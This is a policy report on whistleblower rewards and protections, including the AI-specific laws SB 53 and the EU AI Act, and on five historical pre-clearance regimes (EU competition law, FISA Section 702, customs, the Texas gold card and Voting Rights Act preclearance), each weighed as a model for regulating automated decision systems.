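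Other facts never reach the log. A developer might run safety tests on rented computers and never register the ones its system failed. A clinic manager might tell staff to split a doubled dose into two prescriptions so that both fit the approved category. An auditor may see the two prescriptions, but only someone who was there can report that the manager ordered the split. The penalty may depend on whether the split was deliberate.

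A whistleblower is someone, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing to a person or authority that can act on it. If eight people know about a false declaration and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 57%. The real chance could be much lower, because each may wait for someone else to report it first.

### Protection, confidentiality and rewards

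Laws encourage whistleblowers in three ways. Protection from retaliation lets an employee challenge a dismissal or demotion, but usually only after it has happened. A confidential channel makes it harder for the employer to learn who made the report. A financial reward compensates the employee for the risk that remains.

Whistleblower protection depends on proving why the employer acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sex discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and colleagues with concerns of their own may stay silent because they don't know how a court would rule.

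Confidentiality works badly in small teams. If only three engineers knew about the invented blood-test dates, the operator will suspect all three as soon as the regulator asks about the dates. The regulator can make the source harder to identify by requesting the same records from several operators, or by waiting for the next routine inspection if patients are not in danger.

### The SEC's programme

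The best-known American reward programme belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It works as follows, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026):

1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information, before the agency asks them about the subject.
2. The information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million.
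3. The SEC posts a notice of the case, and the whistleblower applies for an award.
4. The SEC awards between 10% and 30% of the money it collects. It raises the percentage for important information and continued help, and lowers it for unreasonable delay or for taking part in the misconduct.
5. The whistleblower receives the money from a fund that the SEC finances with sanctions from offenders.

If the largest possible award is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes that it should pay the full 30%. That percentage applies to the money the agency collects, not the amount it orders. In fiscal year 2025, one whistleblower helped staff understand complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved staff a lot of time, but the SEC paid nothing because it had collected nothing by the time of its decision.

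The programme paid more than $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. In fiscal year 2026 it made 65 awards worth more than $158 million (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*), although the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. An employee deciding whether to come forward can't know whether the agency will be making many awards or few when it decides the claim.

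### Private suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act, which Congress passed during the Civil War, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf when someone cheats it of money. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the defendant doesn't learn of it, and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The seal lasts at least 60 days, but courts often extend it, sometimes for years. After investigating, the department can take over the case, leave the whistleblower to pursue it alone or ask the court to dismiss it.

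A defendant found liable owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower generally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the department took over the case and 25% to 30% if it didn't. Unlike the SEC's programme, the act has no $1 million threshold, and the whistleblower can continue the case even if the department declines to take it over.

Unpaid customs duties count as money owed to the government, so the act covers misdeclared imports. The United States charges anti-dumping duties of up to 216% on wooden bedroom furniture from China, but not on furniture for other rooms. Kelly Wells, an online furniture retailer, sued the chain Z Gallerie, alleging that it had evaded the duties by describing bedroom furniture as something else. For example, it allegedly listed a dresser from a bedroom collection as a "grand chest" on the customs form. Z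 Gallerie settled for $15 million in 2016 without a finding of liability, and Wells received $2.4 million, or 16%.

Wells didn't work for Z Gallerie, but a competitor could see that the shop was selling the pieces for bedrooms. Outsiders can't see a patient's relabelled prescription in the same way, so a reward programme for automated decisions would have to rely more on employees.

The act could apply to the renewal system if the operator billed Medicare for renewals that broke a condition of payment. If patients paid for the service themselves, the operator could make the same false declaration to the regulator without owing a whistleblower anything. The act's future is also uncertain, because a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that the Constitution does not allow private people to sue under the act, and that ruling went to appeal.

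### Do rewards uncover more fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, all reported between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, ahead of the media and industry regulators at 13% each, auditors at 10% and the SEC at 7%.

The researchers then compared healthcare with other industries. Healthcare companies take a lot of government money, so their employees can often sue under the False Claims Act and claim a share of the money recovered. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% elsewhere. Rewards weren't assigned at random, so the gap may have other causes. For example, a nurse may recognise a bill for treatment that never took place more easily than a bank clerk recognises a false balance sheet. The sample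 also leaves out undiscovered frauds.

In the same study, 82% of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, resigned under pressure or lost responsibilities. Most of these cases predate the stronger protections that Congress passed in 2002 and 2010, and people who reported quietly and kept their jobs are less likely to appear in the study. The figure therefore probably overstates the risk of reporting confidentially today.

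*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. Federal appeals courts have interpreted the False Claims Act differently, which made the expected reward larger in some parts of the country than in others. Where rulings strengthened the incentive, whistleblowers filed more suits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and more of them ended in settlement.

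If money had mainly attracted weak cases, the department would probably have joined a smaller share of cases. This study is therefore the better evidence for rewards, although a ruling that favours whistleblowers can also make defendants more willing to settle, regardless of the quality of the case. Both studies concern fraud against investors or the government, and neither tested rewards for reporting a dangerous system.

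### One engineer's decision

Suppose an engineer earning $200,000 a year discovers the invented blood-test dates. The operator has issued two million renewals under the false declaration, and the fine is $10 for each, or $20 million in total. A reward programme pays 20% of the fine, or $4 million. She expects to wait five years for the reward, so at a discount rate of 5% a year it is worth about $3.1 million today. If she has a 10% chance of receiving it, its expected value today is about $313,000.

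But she also thinks there is a 50% chance that she will lose her job if she reports. She would then spend a year out of work and earn $50,000 less in each of the next five years, a total loss of $450,000. Her expected loss is $225,000, which is less than the expected award, so on money alone she should report. But if a lawyer working on commission takes a third of the award, its expected value falls to $209,000, which is less than her expected loss, so on money alone she should keep quiet.

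The 10% chance may be too high. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, of which two people sent about 12,000. Its 48 awards amount to roughly one for every 310 of the other tips. This ratio is only a rough guide, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and an engineer with copies of the code has a far better case than most tipsters. Even so, the agency can't act on most of the tips it receives. It brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or orders (SEC, 2026).

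The reward is much smaller if the law caps the fine. Under the $1 million cap in California's SB 53, a 30% award would be $300,000, worth about $235,000 today given the five-year wait. With a 10% chance of payment, the engineer would risk $225,000 for an expected $23,500. Under the SEC's terms she would get nothing, because sanctions have to exceed $1 million. For a 30% award to cover her risk, the fine would have to be at least $9.6 million, not counting legal fees.

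| Change to the example with a $1 million fine | Expected reward | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23,500 | $225,000 |
| Legal protection cuts the chance of losing the job to 20% | $23,500 | $90,000 |
| A confidential channel cuts it to 5% | $23,500 | $22,500 |

When fines are small, confidentiality helps a whistleblower much more than a percentage of the fine. A regulator could also promise to replace the lost earnings of anyone whose report it confirms, whatever the size of the fine, and fund this from licence fees.

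AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which whistleblowers may also risk losing. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If the engineer stood to lose $2 million in shares as well as her earnings, the fine would have to exceed $50 million for a 30% award to cover the risk.

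### The law for AI workers in December 2026

| Law | Status | Protection from retaliation | Reporting channel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, mainly for safety staff at frontier developers | Anonymous, inside large developers | None |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive | In force | Yes, for reports of breaches of the AI Act | Anonymous inbox at the AI Office | None |
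| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill | Would include reinstatement and double back pay | Government or employer | None |

The whistleblower section of California's SB 53, which FindLaw reproduces, protects "covered employees" who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and inform directors every quarter.

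SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, this definition is unclear in scope and excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models. LawAI also points out that a danger to 49 people would fall below the act's threshold of more than 50. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualified. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, but the employee can also sue for damages.

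California's older whistleblower law is often more useful for an employee reporting a false declaration. It protects any employee with reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken a law, including SB 53's ban on misleading statements. It would cover the engineer in the renewal example if the false declaration was illegal, even though her employer runs a system and doesn't train frontier models.

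Even when whistleblowers are protected, officials need the expertise to assess their reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that officials must be able to test whether a technical warning is true, and it reports that California's attorney general has said the office is hiring an AI expert.

The European Union's AI Office opened its reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders, can use it (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool covers providers of general-purpose models and other systems that the AI Office supervises, so a nurse worried about a hospital's triage software would usually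 need to report to a national authority instead.

Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* criticised the tool for offering secrecy without full legal protection in its first eight months. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026, as Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) noted. Before then, a report had to concern a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection. The directive bans retaliation, makes the employer prove that it had another reason for any harm to the whistleblower, and also protects colleagues and relatives who might suffer for the report. Because it is a directive, employees have to rely on the national law that implements it.

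In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the bill's most important feature, since many risks from advanced AI aren't illegal yet. The bill also has no threshold of 50 victims.

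The bill had not moved beyond a Senate committee by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, with protection extended to contractors. Neither version had become law by August. Congress often settles the defence bill in December, so anyone relying on this protection will need to read the final text.

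None of these laws pays a reward. An AI worker in the United States can still earn one if the misconduct also cheated investors or the government. For instance, an employee of a listed company that lied to its shareholders about safety tests could report it to the SEC. The award would depend on the harm to shareholders, so reporting a dangerous lie that didn't harm them might earn nothing.

### Objections to paying whistleblowers

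Rewards might attract people who invent or exaggerate wrongdoing. Under both American systems, however, a false report earns nothing unless it leads to a payment by the accused company, and the findings of Dey and colleagues don't suggest that larger rewards led to large numbers of worthless suits. Bad reports mainly burden the agency that has to read them. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal year 2025. These bars don't help an honest operator that spends months answering a mistaken accusation, so the regulator should check a report against records it already holds before demanding more from the operator.

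Employers also worry that staff will take problems to the government instead of to a manager who could fix them the same day. This is a serious concern for an automated system, because another 20,000 renewals go out each day the operator is unaware of a fault. The SEC doesn't require internal reporting but may increase a whistleblower's award for it. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency also treats the date of the internal report as the date they reported to it.

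Other American rules instead encourage employees to go to the regulator first. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's programme, protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee fired after telling only a manager would have to rely on a different, often weaker law. A regulator that wants problems fixed quickly should protect employees equally whether they report to a manager or to the regulator.

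Trade secrets are easier to deal with. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. The engineer could therefore hand over the few lines of code that generate made-up blood-test dates. She would have a much weaker case for copying the whole model or posting the code online. The regulator can reduce the risk further by telling employees which documents it needs and providing a secure way to send them.

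Batch approval strengthens the objection that rewards encourage whistleblowers to delay reporting. If the fine is $10 per renewal and the award is 20%, the engineer's potential award grows by $40,000 each day she waits to report. Waiting 30 days would add $1.2 million, while another 600,000 patients received renewals that nobody had properly checked. A colleague might report first, but if she is the only one who knows, there is little to deter her from waiting.

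The SEC discourages whistleblowers from delaying their reports by cutting awards when the delay is unreasonable, as it did eight times in fiscal year 2025. A regulator of automated decisions could remove most of the temptation to wait by calculating the award only on outputs released up to 30 days after the employee learned of the problem. The operator would still pay the fine for every later output. An employee who needed longer to gather evidence or find a lawyer would keep the award already accrued, but it would not grow after the 30 days.

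## What other pre-clearance regimes show

Governments approved conduct in advance, and sometimes replaced that approval with later checks, long before anyone automated the decisions. Five regimes have records long enough to learn from:

| Regime | What is approved | Who declares | Time to approve | What is checked later | How it failed or changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | Single agreements at first, then whole categories | The companies | Often years; none under a category exemption | Agreements that draw complaints or suspicion | A backlog; companies have judged their own agreements since 2004 |
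| US surveillance, Section 702 | Categories of intelligence and the procedures for collecting it | Two senior officials | 30 days, which the court can extend | Choice of targets and searches of the data | Improper searches; the law lapsed in June 2026 |
| Customs | An importer's trusted status and the release of goods | The importer | About 90 days for status; often hours or less for release | Value, origin and type of goods, from company records | Some importers vanished before anyone could bill them |
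| Texas "gold card" | One doctor's use of one service with one insurer | The doctor, through past requests | Six months of requests, now a year | 5 to 20 claims | About 3% of doctors qualified |
| Voting Rights Act, Section 5 | Each change to voting rules in certain places | The state or local government | 60 days, or longer if officials ask for more information | Discriminatory laws, through lawsuits | Lost its force in 2013 |

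### EU competition law

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring enough benefit to consumers. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the European Commission could grant an exemption, and companies generally had to notify it of the agreement first. For example, a brewery might lend money to 200 pub landlords who promised to buy only its beer for five years. The brewery would send the contract to the Commission and wait, unsure whether a court would enforce it in the meantime.

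By 1967, the Commission had 37,450 cases waiting. At 500 decisions a year, it would have needed 75 years to clear them. Officials closed most later cases with "comfort letters", in which they told a company that they saw no reason to act. These letters did not bind national courts.

The better solution was the block exemption, which approves a whole category of agreements. The Commission adopted the first in 1967. Under the current one for suppliers and buyers, the brewery's contracts are exempt without any filing if neither side has more than 30% of its market, the brewery doesn't set the landlords' prices, and the promise lasts no more than five years. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from a particular agreement, or lift it across a market where similar restrictions cover more than half of the trade. The second power deals with agreements that do harm only in combination, and an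 approval for automated decisions needs a similar power.

Notification also did little to help the Commission detect serious offences, as the law firm WilmerHale (2002) noted. Members of a secret price-fixing cartel had no reason to send in their plans. In 35 years, the Commission prohibited only nine notified agreements about which nobody had complained. WilmerHale also noted that companies sometimes notified an agreement just to delay a national investigation.

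The European Commission's *White Paper on modernisation of the rules implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) concluded that the Commission could no longer maintain its system of clearing agreements that companies notified to it. The EU was about to admit many new members, and the Commission's later proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, warned that thousands more agreements might need clearance. Regulation 1/2003 ended notification in May 2004. Companies now assess their own agreements, and national authorities and courts can also apply the exemption.

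Self-assessment freed officials to investigate, but their investigations are still slow. The Commission adopted 225 enforcement decisions between May 2004 and August 2024 (EU Reporter, *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework*, 2024), or about 11 a year. Its investigations take five years on average (Paul, Weiss, *The European Commission Focuses on Speed and Efficiency*, 2025), and the Google Shopping case took more than seven. The Commission planned to propose faster procedures in the third quarter of 2026 (MLex, *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026*, 2025).

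A five-year delay is tolerable for a beer contract because the contract stays the same while officials review it. In that time, the prescription system would issue 36.5 million renewals and probably go through dozens of versions. A company's lawyers can also judge whether an unusual contract keeps to the spirit of the law, whereas software applies its programmers' reading of the law to every case. Self-assessment is therefore a poor model for automated decisions unless the regulator can investigate within weeks.

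### Section 702 surveillance

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the closest of the five to batch pre-approval. An emergency surveillance order concerns a particular target, but under Section 702 a court approves whole categories of intelligence for up to a year. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit the categories, along with procedures for choosing targets and for storing and searching what the agencies collect. The court also considers the agencies' past compliance, according to a booklet from the Director's office (ODNI).

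The current categories are counterterrorism, foreign governments, weapons proliferation and international drug trafficking, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Board staff wrote the report, and the board's members have not voted on it. Once the court approves the categories, analysts can target foreigners abroad without asking it about each one. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That is more than 250 times the number of individual applications the court handled in 2018, so it could not have considered each target separately.

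Analysts rarely break the rules for choosing targets. The National Security Agency's compliance rate was at least 99.82% from 2021 to 2024. Most of the problems came from FBI searches for Americans. Agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to a target, and FBI staff can search the collection for an American without a warrant.

**What the error rates measure.** Justice Department lawyers review FBI searches and count those that break the rules. The figures below come from ODNI's *28th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025) and ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025):

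| Period | Searches reviewed | Broke any rule | Rate | Should not have been run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–November 2021 | 2,519,931 | 81,289 | 3.2% | 23,488 |
| December 2021–May 2022 | 13,223 | 994 | 7.5% | 290 |
| June–November 2022 | 50,018 | 2,389 | 4.8% | 521 |

The error rate more than doubled between the first two periods, although the total number of errors fell to about a fifth of what it had been. That total, unlike the table, includes errors found while reviewing an internal FBI audit. In the first period, reviewers checked large batches containing nearly two million searches, all of which followed the rules. Without those batches, the first period's rate would have been around 15%, so the FBI may have been improving even though the rate rose. Most of the remaining errors were wrong labels. In the last period, only about 1% of searches should not have been run at all.

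Batches distort error rates because one decision produces many outputs. An FBI analyst can run 50 phone numbers from a terrorist's contact list as a single job, and if two of them fail the test, reviewers count all 50 searches as errors. In the six months to May 2024, the error rate was 5.29%, but it would have been 1.61% without the mistakes of one analyst who had misunderstood the rules. An auditor of automated decisions should report both the number of faulty outputs and the number of separate faults that caused them.

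The FBI began requiring staff to record their reasons for searching for Americans in 2019, and the Attorney General ordered a new audit office in 2020, but reviewers kept finding violations, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. Checks before the search seem to have worked better. From June 2021, a lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more searches, and from September 2023, a batch of any size. Since then, reviewers have found only a few improper searches in batches.

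In 2024, Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every FBI search for an American in advance, and the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days. FBI auditors also check the searches. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026) reports 98.9% compliance. Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reports a similar figure from the inspector general, who found that most of the remaining errors were administrative, such as typing mistakes.

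Three reviews per search are practical because the FBI ran only 7,413 such searches in 2025, about 20 a day, compared with 119,383 in 2022. Some of that fall may be a harmful side effect of the reform. Officials told the oversight board that paperwork, audit fatigue and fear for their careers also discouraged staff from searching, so staff may have missed real threats. An automated system that makes 20,000 decisions a day could use the FBI's solution only for a small, risky part of its work.

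Since 2014, an FBI tool had let analysts filter search results by the people a target was in contact with. In February 2025, the Justice Department decided that each use of the filter was a new search and needed its own justification. The software had kept no record of these uses, so nobody could tell how many there had been. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* argues that the true compliance rate for 2024 and 2025 is therefore unknown. The oversight board's staff thought the harm to privacy was probably minimal, since the filter nearly always returned part of what the analyst had already found.

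Both can be right, but the 98.9% figure covers only the searches in the log. The court again raised concerns about filtering tools when it renewed the procedures on 17 March 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). An approval for automated decisions should define what counts as an output before the operator builds the log. For instance, if a prescription system sorts patients into "urgent" and "can wait" before it decides anything, the sorting may do as much harm as a wrong renewal.

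The published evidence is also old. The review of June to November 2022 is dated September 2024, and ODNI (2025) released it in July 2025. Congress renewed the law in April 2024, before the review was finished. The court hears about individual violations sooner, but members of the public judging the programme in 2025 had figures from before the reforms.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing approvals remain valid until they expire. The Brennan Center calculates that this will happen on 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent.

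In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reported that two senior Democrats were pushing to renew domestic spying powers before the new Congress met. Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Civil liberties groups want a proper debate and a warrant requirement for searches about Americans. As of 18 November, nobody had settled whether the defence bill would include the renewal.

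An expiry date is meant to force a fresh decision, but here the result is a programme that runs for nine months under a repealed law. A regulator could avoid this by shrinking the approved category in steps after the expiry date, which would discourage delay without ending all approvals at once.

The comparison with automation is weakest on correlated errors. One FBI analyst misunderstood rules that most of the others understood. If software had made the same mistake, it would have got every search of that kind wrong. Annual approval also suits written procedures that seldom change. An analyst who doubts a search can ask a lawyer first, but software will do so only if someone has programmed it to recognise doubt.

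### Customs

Customs officers release most goods before fully checking them because ports would otherwise fill up. An American importer declares what the goods are, where they come from and what they are worth. It generally has ten working days after release to pay the estimated duties, and the customs agency usually settles the final amount about ten months later. The importer must keep its records for five years so that auditors can visit and compare its declarations with its invoices and payments. It also posts a bond, which covers at least part of the bill if it fails to pay.

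Trusted-trader schemes also approve the company itself. In the American scheme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, a company describes how it secures its supply chain, and customs officers aim to decide within 90 days whether to certify it. Certified companies' cargo faces fewer inspections. Officers are supposed to visit within a year of certification and at least every four years afterwards. In 2005, Congress's audit office found that the agency was reducing inspections as soon as it had reviewed a company's paperwork, before checking the company's claims in person, and had visited only about one in ten certified members. The visits have since become a legal requirement.

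Britain's experience shows the limits of checking goods after release. From 2011 to 2017, importers declared falsely low prices for Chinese clothes and shoes, some of them below the cost of the raw materials. British customs relied mainly on checks after release, but many of the importers were shell companies with hardly any assets, which had disappeared or become insolvent by the time officials sent the bill. In March 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the UK had broken its obligations by failing to apply effective controls, such as holding suspiciously cheap goods until importers provided security for the duties.

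Post-clearance audit works against companies that will still exist in five years. Requiring a deposit helps with companies that close sooner. A regulator of automated decisions should also block obviously implausible outputs, as British customs officers could have blocked trousers declared at less than the price of the cotton in them.

Customs handles repeated errors better than the other regimes do. A company that uses the wrong tariff code for a product has usually used it on every shipment, so an auditor who spots the mistake once can calculate the duty on all of them. Payment also repairs nearly all of the harm. The same audit of medical decisions would find the pattern, but it could not undo the harm to a patient who had taken the wrong tablets for five years.

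A furniture importer's products and suppliers may change little in four years, so an old inspection still provides some information about the company, but four years is far too long to go between inspections of software that changes every month. An officer at the port can also stop a container that looks odd. An automated system needs an equivalent check, such as holding a random share of outputs for a person to review.

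### The Texas gold card

Many American insurers pay for a scan or procedure only if the doctor gets their approval first, which is called prior authorisation. A 2021 Texas law exempts a doctor from this requirement for a particular service if the insurer approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for that service over six months. Doctors call the exemption a gold card.

Texas's insurance department found that only about 3% of the state's doctors had qualified for an exemption from prior authorization. The rules count each service and each insurer separately, and require at least five requests for each combination. A doctor who makes 60 requests in six months, spread evenly over six services and five insurers, makes only two for each combination and can't qualify for any exemption, even if the insurers approve all 60.

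Small samples also make the test unreliable. With five requests, a single refusal brings the rate down to 80%. A doctor has a 77% chance of passing if 95% of their requests deserve approval, and still has a 33% chance if only 80% do. Because the insurer decides every request, it also controls the record that could end its power to decide, which is a poor arrangement when an insurer saves money by refusing.

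The insurer can later review a random sample of 5 to 20 claims and withdraw the exemption if fewer than 90% meet its criteria. The doctor can appeal to an independent reviewer. With 20 claims, the good doctor would keep the exemption 92% of the time and the weaker one 21% of the time, so the later review is much more reliable than the qualifying test. In 2025, Texas lengthened the qualifying period to a year and required insurers to report how many exemptions they grant. The longer period should roughly double the number of requests counted, though the doctor in the example would still have only four requests.

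An automated system, by contrast, would make five requests within seconds and could supply thousands for every service, so a regulator could demand a far stricter pass mark than 90%. At 90%, 2,000 of its 20,000 daily renewals could be wrong. A gold card is tolerable for one doctor because a bad habit affects only that doctor's patients, and colleagues will usually have different habits. If 500 clinics use the same software, their good records are not 500 independent pieces of evidence, and a serious fault at one clinic should put all 500 exemptions under review.

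The card also belongs to a person, who may request more scans once nobody is checking but otherwise changes little from year to year. Stopping the checks doesn't change how software behaves, although the clinic staff who enter the requests might become less careful. But an update can change the software overnight, so an exemption granted to version 4.2 should not pass automatically to version 4.3.

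### Preclearance under the Voting Rights Act

After the Civil War, the US Constitution banned racial discrimination in voting, but Southern officials kept inventing new ways to practise it. When a court struck down one rule, they passed another. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 broke this cycle by barring certain states and localities from changing any voting rule, from a district map to the location of a polling place, until the Attorney General or a federal court in Washington had cleared the change. The government proposing the change had to show that it had no discriminatory purpose and would not leave minority voters worse off.

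If the Attorney General did not object within 60 days, the change could take effect. Officials typically reviewed 14,000 to 20,000 changes a year. They objected to 14.2% of changes in the first decade, but only 0.16% in the decade before Congress renewed the law in 2006, or perhaps 20 to 30 a year.

Section 5 applied to places that had used devices such as literacy tests and had low voter registration or turnout in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula for choosing these places, 5–4, because it relied on decades-old facts. Section 5 is still law, but it now applies only where a court orders it. The majority took the low objection rate as a sign that conditions had changed. Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that the rate was low because the law was working. She compared ending preclearance to throwing away an umbrella in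 a rainstorm because you are not getting wet.

A low refusal rate can't settle that argument because it is consistent with both explanations. To tell them apart, Congress would have needed to lift the requirement in a few randomly chosen places and see what those places did. A regulator of automated decisions can build such a test into the approval from the start. The case also shows that relying on old evidence is legally risky. The formula was about 40 years out of date in 2013, and Congress has not agreed on a new one.

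Lawsuits now serve as a substitute for pre-clearance, since Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act still lets voters and the Justice Department sue over discriminatory rules anywhere in the country. One Texas law went through both pre-clearance and a Section 2 lawsuit. The state passed a strict photo ID requirement for voters in 2011, and a federal court refused to clear it in August 2012, before it had affected an election. Hours after the *Shelby County* ruling, Texas announced that it would enforce the law.

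Opponents of Texas's voter ID law sued. In October 2014, a trial judge found that about 608,000 registered voters lacked the right identification and ruled the law discriminatory, but higher courts let Texas use it in that November's election. An appeals court agreed in July 2016 that the law had a discriminatory effect, and Texas used a softer version that November. Preclearance had stopped the law before anyone voted under it, while the lawsuits took three years. North Carolina passed a package of voting restrictions weeks after *Shelby County*, and opponents also needed three years to have it struck down, too late to change how the elections in between were held.

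The effect on turnout is less clear. Morris and Grange of the Brennan Center, which supports voting rights, reported in 2024 that the gap between white and Black turnout had grown almost twice as fast in places that used to need clearance as in similar places elsewhere. The political scientists Komisarchik and White found little sign that the ruling had reduced minority turnout in the elections soon after it, possibly because campaigns worked harder to get people to vote. Turnout is also a rough measure of the harm, because someone who loses two days' wages to get an identity card and then votes still counts as a voter.

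After-the-fact remedies can also weaken once a legislature has come to depend on them. In *Brnovich v. DNC* (2021), the Supreme Court made it harder to win a Section 2 case against rules on how people vote. In 2023, a federal appeals court covering seven states held that private citizens could not sue under Section 2 at all. The Supreme Court heard a further challenge, *Louisiana v. Callais*, in October 2025, and any current assessment of the remedy has to start with its ruling.

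A voting rule is more like a software update than a single automated decision, because it applies to everyone at once and one bad clause can affect 608,000 people. Section 5 is therefore the best of the five models for approving changes to a system. But a 60-day wait did little harm because elections come every year or two, whereas a developer may need to fix a security flaw the same afternoon. Section 5 was also aimed at officials who were trying to discriminate. Software's worst errors may be ones that nobody at the company intended or noticed, so a review of the company's purpose would miss them.

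### A proposal for approval by Congress

LawAI's 2026 proposal, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, would require advance approval for some of the US government's own uses of AI. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments at home, and ban AI in them by default. To use a system, the President would have to submit a description of it, with test results, safeguards, permitted users and permitted changes. Congress would then negotiate and pass an ordinary law to approve it.

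The Senate confirms heads of department but not the thousands of people below them, partly because each can do limited damage and many would refuse an illegal order. The argument is that an AI system replacing those staff could do the work of a whole department, with neither fear of prosecution nor conscience to restrain it. A government could, for example, use it to search lawful data for crimes by its opponents while ignoring its friends, and the victims would find this selective targeting very hard to prove in court.

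To keep the workload manageable, Congress would approve some things in advance, including all testing and development and narrow systems unlikely to displace many civil servants. It could allow security updates but forbid new, riskier uses, and let deployments expand as confidence in them grew. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A new office with its own technical experts would advise members of both parties, so Congress would not have to rely on the executive's account of its own systems.

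LawAI concedes that a gridlocked Congress may be a poor judge of complex technology. Section 702 strengthens that objection. Members of both parties wanted to renew a programme they considered vital, yet they let the law lapse. A useful AI system could wait years for a vote, and officials who need it would be tempted to describe it as "testing" or split it into several narrow tools. Regulation 17 failed for a similar reason, because every approval had to come from one body in Brussels.

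The proposal is still sound for a few uses where a later remedy would come too late, as it did for Texas voters in 2014. It would work best if Congress approved categories with strict limits, required each approval to expire, and let a body that can decide within weeks approve individual versions.
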